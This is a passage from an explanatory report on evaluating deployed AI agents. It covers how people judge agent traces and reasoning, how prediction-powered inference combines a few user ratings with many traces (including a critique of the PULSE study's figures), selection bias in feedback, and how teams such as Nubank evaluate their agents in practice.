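| Measure | Usual display | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time on all tasks | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
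| Confidence when people missed the error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The new display didn't help participants find more errors. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain in accuracy came from accepting two right answers that they had rejected with the usual display. The time they saved on the errors they found could be due to chance. The increase in confidence is the only effect in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does.

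The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as complete still got a tick. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the displays.

Other research has found that people can be confident about work they haven't checked properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave each of 36 people six programming tasks to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants could read the code and run their own tests, and the instructions warned them that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. They still failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and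 in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. On average, they rated their thoroughness 4.14 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The ratings were useful for comparing the same person's tasks but not for comparing people, because someone who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more.

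People may judge an agent's run more critically after seeing the previous one fail, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came right after one that had failed its checks, but in only 1 of 11 when they did a task with correct code in between. This evidence is weak because the second group included only six people.

### Reading a model's reasoning

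Some experiments have tested whether reasoning and explanations help people judge a model's answers to questions. These models didn't use tools, so the results may not apply to an agent's trace of bookings and database changes.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge answers to hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Of the five groups of 25, one saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer.

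| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against an answer improve their judgment. Their figures only partly support this. Seeing the full reasoning increased acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without increasing acceptance of wrong ones. When people saw only the answer, 47% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 41% to 44% in the other groups. People who saw arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, but each group judged only about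 100 wrong answers, so the seven-point improvement over seeing the answer alone could be chance.

The study also shows why an evaluator shouldn't treat "helpful" as meaning "accurate". In 83% of cases, participants said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written the argument afterwards. The figure for the model's own reasoning was 57%. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgments were correct, compared with 67% when they didn't find it helpful.

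People may also prefer formats that make errors harder to find. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six formats for presenting reasoning about maths, factual and logic questions on 50 people recruited from university classes. Some examples contained a planted error. The most popular format, preferred overall by 26% of participants, stated a plan and then carried it out. But participants located the error in only 57% of the faulty examples in this format, compared with 95% for plain step-by-step reasoning. They also wrongly reported errors in 19% of the error-free examples in the planned format, compared with 8% in the plain one.

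Each participant saw each format only once in this test, so a few people could account for the difference in false alarms. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers planted errors in the factual questions for only two of the six formats. Preference and accuracy don't always conflict, since the specification in the browser study was the most preferred display and also had the highest accuracy.

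An explanation may add little when people can already check an answer themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged answers to competition maths problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification, a difference of about four judgments out of 152.

Zhu and colleagues then used model judges to test ways of improving justifications. Changing the style didn't help the judges spot wrong answers, but adding new information did. That information came from comparing the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem for maths, and from an outside fact-check for factual questions. People may not benefit similarly, but the result suggests that an agent's checklist would be more useful if it included evidence from outside the agent's own account.

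### Reviewing plans and steps as the agent works

A user who sees the plan in advance could correct a mistake before it does harm. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

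Three of the tasks started with flawed plans. Among people who couldn't edit these plans, 79% to 97% trusted them to produce the right outcome. Being able to edit plans didn't make people better at telling which ones to trust. Some of this trust was reasonable, since the agent completed the credit card task 78% of the time when nobody intervened, even though at least one step in its plan didn't match the correct sequence of actions.

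Editing sometimes made good plans worse. The plan for setting an alarm was already correct, but letting people edit it first lowered success from 95% to 75% when the agent carried it out without supervision. Editing helped with a currency exchange whose plan had wrongly combined two transactions in one step, but success rose only from zero to between 10% and 13%.

Supervising the actions helped most when the agent made a mistake that people could recognize. For a trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people could correct each action, success rose from 6% to 23%. But across all six tasks, average success was 54% when people weren't involved and 56% when they were involved in both the planning and the actions. The agent used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model, so a current agent would make different mistakes. People might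 still trust a plausible plan too readily.

A more recent study, *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026), introduced PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses after each step to show the formula it used and explain why. Users can ask questions, correct that step, or try an alternative without losing the original. Sixteen people used PISTA for one task and a version without these features for another.

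Participants understood PISTA's work better than the basic version's. When they explained what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.38 relevant points with PISTA and 2.94 with the basic version. They also wrote shorter instructions with PISTA, because they could correct one step without describing the whole task again. Sessions with PISTA uncovered slightly more problems (2.12 against 1.75), though this count includes problems that the tool pointed out.

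The finished spreadsheets were hardly any better with PISTA. Participants completed 53% of the subtasks with it and 50% without it, yet they rated it as significantly more helpful and felt more in control. One participant trusted it more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. Understanding and control are valuable in themselves, but an evaluator who saw only the helpfulness ratings might conclude that PISTA produced better spreadsheets.

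Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also cite a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate computers. The method had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on how well they could correct them. Pausing an agent therefore gives users a chance to intervene, but they still need to recognize the problem and know how to fix it.

### What to show before asking for a rating

For the hotel booking, a short list of requirements and assumptions would be a better starting point than a flowchart or the full trace. The second browser study only weakly supports this, but the list would also give the employee specific things to confirm or correct.

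| What to show the employee | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Two nights, Monday to Wednesday | Reservation system |
| $205 a night, under the $220 cap | Reservation system and travel policy |
| Assumed that a ten-minute walk is near enough | The agent's choice of hotel |
| Assumed that free cancellation isn't needed | The booking terms |
| Found no information about noise | Tool results |

The display should show a green tick only when code or a person has checked the fact, not when the agent reports it. The full trace should stay one click away, because participants in the browser studies often needed it to understand how the agent reached an answer.

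Showing this list may change the rating, so the company should first ask whether the agent understood the request and whether its manner was acceptable. It can then show the list and ask whether the booking meets the employee's needs. Keeping both answers lets an evaluator see how many people changed their minds. The second answer may reflect a new preference rather than a newly discovered mistake. For example, an employee may realize only on reading the list that free cancellation would be useful. Asking employees what changed would help separate the two.

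To test whether a display informs people or just reassures them, the company could also take stored runs, plant a fault such as the wrong week in half of them, and randomly assign employees to different displays. The invented ratings below show what might happen.

| Display | Average for sound runs | Average for faulty runs | Overall average if 20% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reply only | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.16 |
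| Requirements and assumptions | 4.3 | 3.0 | 4.04 |
| Flowchart | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.56 |

Employees rate the agent highest on average when they see the flowchart, but their ratings separate sound runs from faulty ones no better than ratings based on the final reply. When they see the list of requirements and assumptions, they notice more of the faults, so the overall average falls. A company that chose the display with the highest ratings would therefore learn less about its agent than it would with the list.

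For the same reason, two hotel agents in a trial should have the same display, name and description. Asking employees how thoroughly they checked the booking would help the company interpret the ratings, but a high rating from someone who says they checked everything doesn't prove that the dates are right.

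## How can a few ratings and many traces be combined into one estimate?

Most users will never answer a company's questions, however well they are worded, but the company may still have a trace of every run. If a program could predict from the trace how the employee would have rated the hotel booking, the company could learn from thousands of unrated runs as well as the few rated ones. Many of the predictions will be wrong, so the company also needs a way to correct for their errors.

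Chen and colleagues built a method called PULSE to study the coding agent OpenHands. It collects ratings after each piece of work, trains a model to predict the missing ones, and combines the two into one estimate. They used it on more than 36,000 sessions from over 15,000 users. The 1,747 rated sessions averaged 4.07 stars out of 5.

### Predicting the missing ratings

The predictor uses 15 features of each session. Two are the tone and number of the user's messages, and a third is the type of task, such as fixing bugs. Seven record whether the agent made a particular kind of mistake, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. The other five record whether the session included commands such as "commit" and "push", which save and share code. A small language model, GPT-5-mini, labels the tone, the task type and the mistakes. The message count and the commands come from the session's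 log.

For the seven mistake features, GPT-5-mini looks for evidence only in what the user wrote. If the agent skips its tests and the user doesn't notice, the feature for that mistake stays at "no". PULSE, as Chen and colleagues tested it, therefore uses little of the evidence that only a trace contains. For a trip-planning agent, they suggest as features the number and tone of messages, the type of travel, and whether the agent reserved a hotel. A company could add whether the agent opened the travel policy, but that would help predict ratings only if it affected something users noticed.

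Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of predictor. The best was a random forest that averaged the predictions of 400 decision trees. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with users' ratings, so they accounted for about 8% of the variation in ratings. Three model judges from 2025 that read the whole session did worse, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.23. The most useful features were the user's tone and whether the session included a push, although pushes on their own were only weakly related to ratings.

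### Correcting the predictions

PULSE combines ratings and predictions by prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that uses the rated runs to measure the predictor's average error. For the average rating of one version of an agent, the formula is

estimate = Ȳ + λ(f̄ᵤ − f̄ᵣ)

Ȳ is the average of the actual ratings, f̄ᵤ is the average prediction for the unrated runs, and f̄ᵣ is the average prediction for the rated runs. The evaluator chooses λ (lambda), the weight given to the predictions. When λ = 0, the estimate is the ordinary average rating, Ȳ.

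Suppose employees rate 200 runs of the hotel agent at 4.10 on average. The predictor averages 4.00 on those runs and 3.80 on 4,000 unrated ones. At λ = 1, the estimate is 4.10 + (3.80 − 4.00) = 3.90. The predictor was 0.10 too low on average for the rated runs, so the formula adds 0.10 to its average for the unrated ones.

A predictor that always guesses one star too low does no harm, because the missing star lowers both averages of predictions and cancels out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that for any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased even when the predictor is biased. This helps when a model judge is strict. Without the correction, intervals based on predictions missed the true value in every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method.

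### What PULSE found about coding agents

Chen and colleagues tested three design choices: the language model, whether the agent shows users a task list, and how soon it summarizes older parts of the conversation to save memory. They randomly assigned a version of the agent to each new conversation. The table gives the change in average satisfaction, with 95% intervals.

| Change | Ratings alone | Ratings and predictions |
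|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet | 3.9% (−4.0 to 11.8) | 5.0% (2.0 to 8.1) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet to GPT-5 | −7.5% (−13.6 to −1.3) | −6.9% (−11.6 to −2.1) |
| No task list to visible task list | 5.3% (−0.3 to 10.9) | 3.1% (1.4 to 4.9) |
| Earlier summaries | 3.2% (−4.7 to 11.0) | 5.8% (−1.6 to 13.2) |

With ratings alone, only the change to GPT-5 had a clear effect. Adding predictions made the newer Claude model and the task list look like clear improvements too.

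The features give some clues about why users liked GPT-5 less. GPT-5 sessions averaged 13.5 user messages, compared with 19.2 for Claude 4 Sonnet, and 45% included a push, compared with 61%. Chen and colleagues suggest that users gave up earlier with GPT-5. GPT-5-mini also found fewer mistakes in the GPT-5 sessions, including misunderstandings in 18% of them, compared with 28% for Claude 4 Sonnet. But it looks for complaints in users' messages, so it may have found fewer mistakes partly because users wrote less.

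Users' ratings also differed from benchmark results. GPT-5 beat Claude 4 Sonnet on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the seven matching task types. For writing code from scratch, GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark, but its ratings were 17.9% lower. Chen and colleagues report a weak negative correlation between the benchmark differences and the rating differences, as −0.11 in one place and −0.18 in another, but the seven pairs of figures they print give about +0.30. Seven pairs are too few to establish a correlation of either sign, and some task types had only about 35 ratings, but the results do show that a model can lead on a benchmark without leading in users' ratings.

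### How much a weak predictor can help

Chen and colleagues report that predictions narrowed their intervals by 39.5% on average. Based on the variance of the estimate, a predictor with a correlation of 0.29 should narrow them far less.

Let n be the number of rated runs and N the number of unrated ones. The ratings have standard deviation σ_Y, the predictions have standard deviation σ_f, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between them. The estimate has two independent parts: the average of (rating − λ × prediction) over the rated runs, and λ times the average prediction over the unrated runs. Adding their variances gives

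variance = (σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²)/n + λ²σ_f²/N

This is smallest when

λ = ρσ_Y / [σ_f(1 + n/N)]

which is the value that Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, derive for estimating an average. Substituting it into the variance gives

smallest variance = (σ_Y²/n) × [1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)]

The first factor is the variance of the ordinary average rating, and the predictions can at best multiply it by the term in brackets. With ρ = 0.29 and 20 unrated runs for every rated one, that term is 1 − 0.0841/1.05, or about 0.92. An interval's width depends on the square root of the variance, so the interval narrows by about 4%, and 200 ratings become as informative as 217 would be without the predictions. Even unlimited unrated runs would narrow it by only 4.3%. Narrowing it by 39.5% would need a correlation of about 0.8.

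The appendix to Chen and colleagues' paper gives the narrowing for all three predictors, which the table compares with the formula.

| Predictor | Correlation with ratings | Narrowing by the formula | Average reported | Range over four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 2.8% | 4.0% | 2.8–5.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.27 | 3.5% | 19.0% | 1.0–50.9% |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 4.1% | 39.5% | 5.5–65.0% |

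Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features, narrows the intervals roughly as much as the formula predicts. The other two correlate only slightly better with ratings but narrow the intervals much more. If this extra narrowing came from a difference in how Chen and colleagues calculated the two kinds of interval, it should appear with logistic regression too.

Chen and colleagues attribute the variation between tests to differences in how well the predictor explains each test's sessions. Some variation is normal, but a 65% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.96. With 150 ratings per version, chance would usually move a correlation of 0.29 by no more than about 0.15.

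A more likely explanation is that the predictor was trained on the same ratings used to correct it. Random forests and boosted trees can nearly memorize their training examples, while a weighted sum of a few features can't. To measure the correlations, Chen and colleagues split the rated sessions into five parts and predicted each part with a model trained on the other four. They don't say whether they also used these held-out predictions in the correction. If the correction used a predictor trained on the same sessions, its errors on them would look too small and the intervals would be too narrow. Recalculating the intervals with held-out predictions would show whether this happened.

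*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage this mistake can do. Song and colleagues estimated four quantities from housing data, using a predictor trained partly on the 1,000 labelled examples they also used for the correction. The intervals shrank to about a third of their usual width. They should have contained the true value 90% of the time, but for three of the four quantities they did so only 47% to 54% of the time. When Song and colleagues kept the training data separate and tuned λ, coverage was 88% to 95%, and the intervals were only 1% to 8% narrower than usual.

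A company with few ratings may not want to set some aside for training. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) avoids this by splitting the ratings into, say, ten parts and training ten predictors, each on a different nine of them. The correction for each rated run uses the one predictor that wasn't trained on that run, and the unrated runs get the average of all ten predictions. Every rating therefore helps with both training and correction. A model judge that was never given the company's ratings also avoids the problem. The best judge in Chen and colleagues' study had a correlation of 0.23, which would narrow intervals by about 2.6% without any training.

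If the true narrowing is 4%, two of the four results change. With the same estimated effects, the intervals would run from about −2.6% to 12.6% for the newer Claude model and from −2.3% to 8.5% for the task list, so both would include zero. Only the drop with GPT-5 would remain clear, and it was already clear from the ratings alone.

The error would also mislead anyone planning a new trial. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many labels a study needs, given its predictor's accuracy. Suppose a company would need 200 ratings without predictions. With a correlation of 0.29, it would still need about 184, but if it trusted the 39.5% figure, it would collect only about 73. With very few ratings, predictions can make the estimate worse. Song and colleagues cite a result by Mani et al. showing that, for normally distributed data, a predictor this weak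 helps only with at least 14 ratings.

### When raters differ from everyone else

The formula assumes that the rated runs are like a random sample of all runs. If they aren't, the predictor's average error may differ between rated and unrated runs, which would make the correction wrong.

The hotel example shows signs of this problem. The predictor averaged 4.00 on the rated runs and 3.80 on the others. If individual predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap is about 5.5 times its standard error, so it would almost never arise by chance. The rated and unrated runs must differ, and the estimate of 3.90 accounts for the difference only as far as the predictor's features capture it.

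An evaluator can correct the estimate if the chance of a rating depends only on recorded information. In Chen and colleagues' data, rated sessions tended to have more messages. Suppose the hotel agent has 500 long conversations and 500 short ones. Employees rate 50 of the long ones, with an average of 3.6, and 10 of the short ones, with an average of 4.4. The plain average of the 60 ratings is 3.73. Each rated long conversation represents 10 conversations, and each rated short one represents 50. Weighting the ratings by these numbers gives 4.0, which is right if the employees who rated short conversations are typical of everyone who had one.

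The same weights can be used in the predictor's correction. They make the estimate noisier, since ten employees' ratings now determine half of the result. They can't correct for missing ratings from a group that never rates anything, such as people who close the window as soon as they see the confirmation.

Weights based on the trace fail when users' opinions affect whether they leave a rating. If two employees have equally short conversations and only the unhappy one rates, the trace can't show that the missing rating would have been higher. Song and colleagues simulated this by making expensive homes two, five or ten times as likely to have a known price. Every method they tried was biased, including the one that ignored predictions. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) argues that user feedback usually works this way, because people respond when something delights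 them or, more often, when something breaks. It cites a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% from raw feedback and 83% after correction. A correction that large depends heavily on its assumptions about the users who gave no feedback.

Comparing two versions is safer than estimating the quality of one, because the same bias may affect both and cancel out. It won't cancel out if the version affects which users give ratings. If dissatisfied GPT-5 users tended to leave without rating while dissatisfied Claude users gave low ratings, the ratings would understate how much people preferred Claude.

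Choosing runs at random removes the problem for anything a hired reviewer can judge. For matters of taste, the company can choose 200 employees at random and follow up until nearly all of them answer. Some runs can have a higher chance of being chosen than others, as long as the company sets the chances and weights the results to match. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) spend more of the labelling budget on items where the predictors leave the most uncertainty. The company shouldn't use early results to choose which runs to label next unless its method allows for that. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work applying the technique to AI evaluation assumes that evaluators choose items without regard to earlier answers.

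### A precise estimate of satisfaction

Even if all these assumptions hold, PULSE estimates how users would have rated the agent, not how often it completed the task. If the agent books the wrong week in 10% of runs and employees haven't noticed, more traces will produce a narrower interval around the same high average. Adding the wrong dates to the predictor's features wouldn't change this, because the ratings used to train it aren't lower for those runs. The *GAUGE* results are another reason not to treat the estimate as a success rate.

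The company can replace the ratings with checks and use the same formula to estimate success. Suppose a person checks 200 randomly chosen runs against the reservation system and the travel policy, and 80% pass. A model judge passes 82% of the same runs and 78% of 4,000 others. At λ = 1, the estimated success rate is 80 + (78 − 82) = 76%.

Predictions may help much more with estimating task success, because judges often agree with people more about task success than about user satisfaction. In Ma and colleagues' study of simulated phone apps, the judge's verdicts imply a correlation of about 0.72 with the experts' verdicts. With 20 unchecked runs for every checked one, a correlation that high would narrow the interval by 29%, about as much as doubling the number of runs that people check.

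### When ratings and traces disagree

Separate averages for satisfaction and success don't show how often the two occur together. If 80% of runs are correct and users are satisfied with 80% of runs, anywhere from 60% to 80% of runs could be both correct and satisfying. The evaluator has to match each rating with its own trace to find the actual overlap. The four possible combinations of correctness and satisfaction call for different responses.

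| Rating | Trace | What it suggests | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Clean | The run probably went well, unless the user and the checks both missed something | Read a small random sample |
| Good | Faulty | The user hasn't noticed the fault, the fault did no harm, or the check is wrong | Check the end state, then read the trace |
| Bad | Clean | The agent missed a preference or an unstated requirement, or the cause lies outside the trace | Read the comment or ask the user |
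| Bad | Faulty | The agent probably failed, though the user may be unhappy about something else | Fix the fault and compare it with the comment |

When a fault could be serious, reviewers should first check runs with a good rating and a faulty trace, because user complaints won't reveal them. The five-star hotel booking that breaks the travel policy is one example. Some of these faults will be false alarms, especially if a model judge checked the traces and real faults are rare, so a person should confirm the fault before anyone changes the agent.

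A bad rating with a clean trace may mean that the rubric is incomplete. If several employees complain that they couldn't cancel, the company can add free cancellation to the rubric and rescore its stored traces. If one employee complains that ten minutes is too far to walk, the company would do better to save that as a personal preference. A complaint about a noisy room may require neither change, because the agent's mistake was calling the room quiet without evidence.

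Unrated runs don't fit anywhere in the table, and predicted ratings shouldn't be used to place them. A correlation of 0.29 can slightly improve an average over thousands of runs, but it is of very little use for judging whether a particular employee was happy.

### One score, separate scores or a minimum standard

A company choosing between versions of its agent needs a rule for using both measures. Suppose it has three versions and converts satisfaction to a scale from 0 to 100.

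| | Version P | Version Q | Version R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct bookings | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| Satisfaction | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Score with 80% weight on correctness | 91.6 | 90.4 | 83.6 |
| Score with equal weights | 83.5 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| Score with 30% weight on correctness | 78.1 | 83.9 | 87.6 |

Each version wins under one set of weights. Equal weights mean the company would accept one more wrong booking in every hundred for one more point of satisfaction, which few managers would knowingly do. A weighted score makes more sense when both parts have a real cost in the same unit. For example, the company might know that a wrong booking costs $400 on average and an unhappy employee costs $30 in time spent rebooking by phone.

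Reporting separate scores prevents a gain on one measure from hiding a loss on another. According to *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), the live testing service Agent Arena separates three signals: whether users confirm that the agent completed the task, whether they praise or complain, and how much effort they spend steering it. The steering measure counts both turns that needed no correction and the burden of repeated corrections. An agent that finishes the job after six corrections would therefore score differently from one that gets it right at once. But when one version is more accurate and another is better liked, separate scores don't determine which is better overall.

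For the hotel agent, the better rule is usually to set a minimum standard for correctness, then choose the option employees prefer among those that meet it. If at least 90% of bookings must be correct, the company rejects R and chooses Q over P because employees like Q more. The choice still depends on the threshold, since a minimum of 95% would leave only P. However, a manager can more easily debate whether one wrong booking in ten is acceptable than whether correctness deserves a weight of 0.5 or 0.8.

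The company also has to allow for sampling error when a score is near the threshold. If Q got 93% of 200 test bookings right, the margin of error is about 3.5 points, so Q's true rate could be just below 90%. Testing 1,000 bookings would reduce the margin to about 1.6 points. Some requirements need a separate limit, because an agent could meet the 90% standard while sharing employees' medical appointments with hotels in 1% of runs.

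## How do teams evaluate deployed agents in practice?

Most teams that run agents have people check the results, and about half also use model judges. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams, starting with their own professional contacts, and surveyed 306 practitioners reached through a conference, a meetup, an online course and social media. Their main results cover the 86 respondents whose systems were in use or on trial.

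Of the 31 people who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% used human review, 52% used model judges and 42% used fixed rules. With so few respondents, the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 points, even if people who attend agent conferences are typical. Respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is the share of teams that use human review at all, not the share that depend on it most. "Human review" includes an engineer approving an agent's suggestion before it takes effect.

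Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers. They relied on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring instead. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also used human reviewers. In two of these teams, experts reviewed the cases where the judge had low confidence and a random sample of those where it had high confidence. The random sample matters because a judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high, as Mohammadi's test showed.

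LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports similar figures from a public survey in late 2025, with 60% using human review and 53% using model judges. About 89% of respondents had some way to monitor their agents, but only 52% ran tests on a fixed set of tasks, and 23% of those with agents in everyday use did no evaluation at all. LangChain sells monitoring tools, and 63% of its 1,340 respondents worked in technology, so monitoring is probably less common elsewhere.

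Surveys from 2026 suggest that agents are gaining more power to act while confidence in automated tests remains low. Amplify Partners' *the 2026 ai engineering report* (2026) found that 89% of teams using agents let them write data, up from 52% a year earlier. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) reports that Amplify, an investment firm, ran the survey with two software companies and got 1,048 responses. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) found that half of the 157 enterprises it covered had released an agent that passed their own tests and then failed a customer. Only one in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation.

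In July, 75% of respondents with autonomous agents allowed some changes to live systems based on automated test results alone, or planned to within a year. A month later, the figure was 56% (Plumb, 2026, *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*). A different mix of respondents may explain part of this large drop.

Some teams collect plenty of evidence but can't use it. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences. Many could see that their product was failing but couldn't tell whether the cause was the instructions, the search for information or the model itself.

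### A bank's customer-support agents

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, built its agents so that engineers could trace a failure to one part. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps customers whose new card hasn't arrived. It can look up their details, check the delivery and order a replacement. Engineers version its instructions, procedures and tool descriptions separately, so they can change one and retest.

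Three operations analysts labelled past conversations pass or fail on five criteria and explained each decision, and the majority label counted. A program then tuned the model judge's instructions. It used a stronger model to suggest new wording based on the judge's mistakes and the analysts' explanations, and kept the versions that worked best. The table shows the judge's accuracy on conversations held back from tuning.

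| Criterion | Labelled examples | Always giving the commonest label | First instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reissuing the card | 888 | 51% | 78% | 82% |
| Verifying the customer's input | 90 | 78% | 69% | 89% |
| Checking the delivery data | 816 | 57% | 58% | 73% |
| Keeping replies concise | 246 | 51% | 74% | 77% |
| Resolving the issue completely | 90 | – | – | – |

Before tuning, the judge did worse on the second criterion than a program that gave every conversation the same label. The improvement to 89% is less certain than it looks, because the test used only about 27 conversations and the tuned judge labeled just three more correctly than that program would have. On delivery data, the tuned judge was still wrong about a quarter of the time.

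Gupta and colleagues call for a minimum level of agreement between human raters before a team trusts a judge, and treat a kappa or alpha above 0.8 as high. But they report agreement between models, not between their three analysts, and models can agree because they make the same mistakes. On reissuing cards, tuning raised the kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini from 0 to 0.745, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.95. They attribute the zero to GPT-4.1-mini giving every conversation the same label. That is hard to reconcile with that model's 78% accuracy in the table, since a constant label would be right only about half the time.

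The team used the judge's scores to drop weak versions and tested ten others on customers, starting each at 1% of traffic. The original version could only search help articles or transfer the customer to a person. In response to failures the judges found, the team added a step-by-step procedure, delivery tracking, detection of frustrated customers, card replacement and limits on length. When the team switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up customer data unless told to, so the team instructed it to call tools before replying. GPT-5 then failed less often on every criterion except conciseness.

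Nubank measures satisfaction by asking customers how likely they are to recommend the service, right after the conversation. Such scores usually equal the percentage of enthusiastic answers minus the percentage of unenthusiastic ones. The table gives the change for five agents, in percentage points.

| Agent | Satisfaction score | Final score compared with human staff | Resolved without a person |
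|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | −23.6 | +2.9 |
| Card management | +38.3 | −1.1 | +4.8 |
| Card delivery | +37 | −10 | +29 |
| Product explanations | +12.3 | −6.2 | −1.5 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | −7.1 | +7.5 |

Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to staff. This can't fully explain the card-delivery result, because the share of cases resolved without a person rose too. But it makes the comparison with human staff uneven, since staff receive the cases the agent couldn't handle. Customers also gave their ratings before a replacement card could arrive, so the scores have the same weakness as the ratings in the *GAUGE* study.

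The card-delivery versions that the judges failed less often also satisfied customers more. The best two cut the judges' failure rate by about 20 to 25 points and raised satisfaction by 37 points. But in debt management, satisfaction rose by 40 points although the failure rate fell by only 3.5. A team therefore can't assume that the size of an improvement in its own tests predicts how much customer satisfaction will rise.

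### Choosing which runs to read

Nubank's routine resembles the usual advice to read a sample of runs, name the failures, turn the recurring ones into checks, test any automated judge against human judgments, and compare versions of the agent on live traffic. The choice of sample limits the later steps, because a team won't write a check for a failure it hasn't seen.

Suppose the hotel agent handles 1,000 trips and employees rate 50 of them, or 5%. The agent makes a mistake on 100 of the trips. Employees notice 40 of these mistakes, such as a hotel far from the client, and miss the other 60, such as a room that breaks the travel policy.

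| | All runs | Rated | Rated badly | Expected in a random 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 37 | 5 | 90 |
| Faulty, and the employee noticed | 40 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Faulty, and the employee didn't notice | 60 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 15 | 100 |

Reading the 15 badly rated runs is efficient, since ten of them are faulty, but it finds none of the faults that the employee missed, which are most of the faults. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because 10,000 runs would produce about 150 bad ratings and still no unnoticed faults among them. A random sample of 100 runs takes longer to read but should contain about six unnoticed faults.

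Random samples can miss rare faults. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault, a team has to read a number of runs equal to roughly 3 divided by the fault's frequency, or 30 runs for a fault in 10% of runs and 300 for a fault in 1%. Teams can find rare faults faster by looking at unusually long runs, repeated attempts or strange sequences of tool calls. They can also use a model judge to pick out suspicious runs, but it will favour the kinds of problem it already recognises. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach engineers to evaluate AI products, therefore advise in *AI Evals* that every batch include some random runs.

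### From notes to checks

*Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) recommends that someone who knows the subject read the runs and write free-form notes before creating categories. A rubric written first can draw the reader's attention away from problems it doesn't mention, and people's criteria change as they read. For the hotel agent, the notes might say "called it quiet, no source" or "asked for the budget twice". The reader then groups similar notes into named failures and counts the notes in each group to see which problems are common enough to work on.

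They suggest starting with about 100 varied runs and continuing until new runs stop revealing new kinds of failure. The reviewer should read at least the first 30 alone, because early suggestions from a model could influence what they notice. After that, an agent can search for similar cases. In *Automating Error Analysis*, Husain (2026) describes a tool that chooses which runs to show next and updates the list of failures as the reviewer writes notes.

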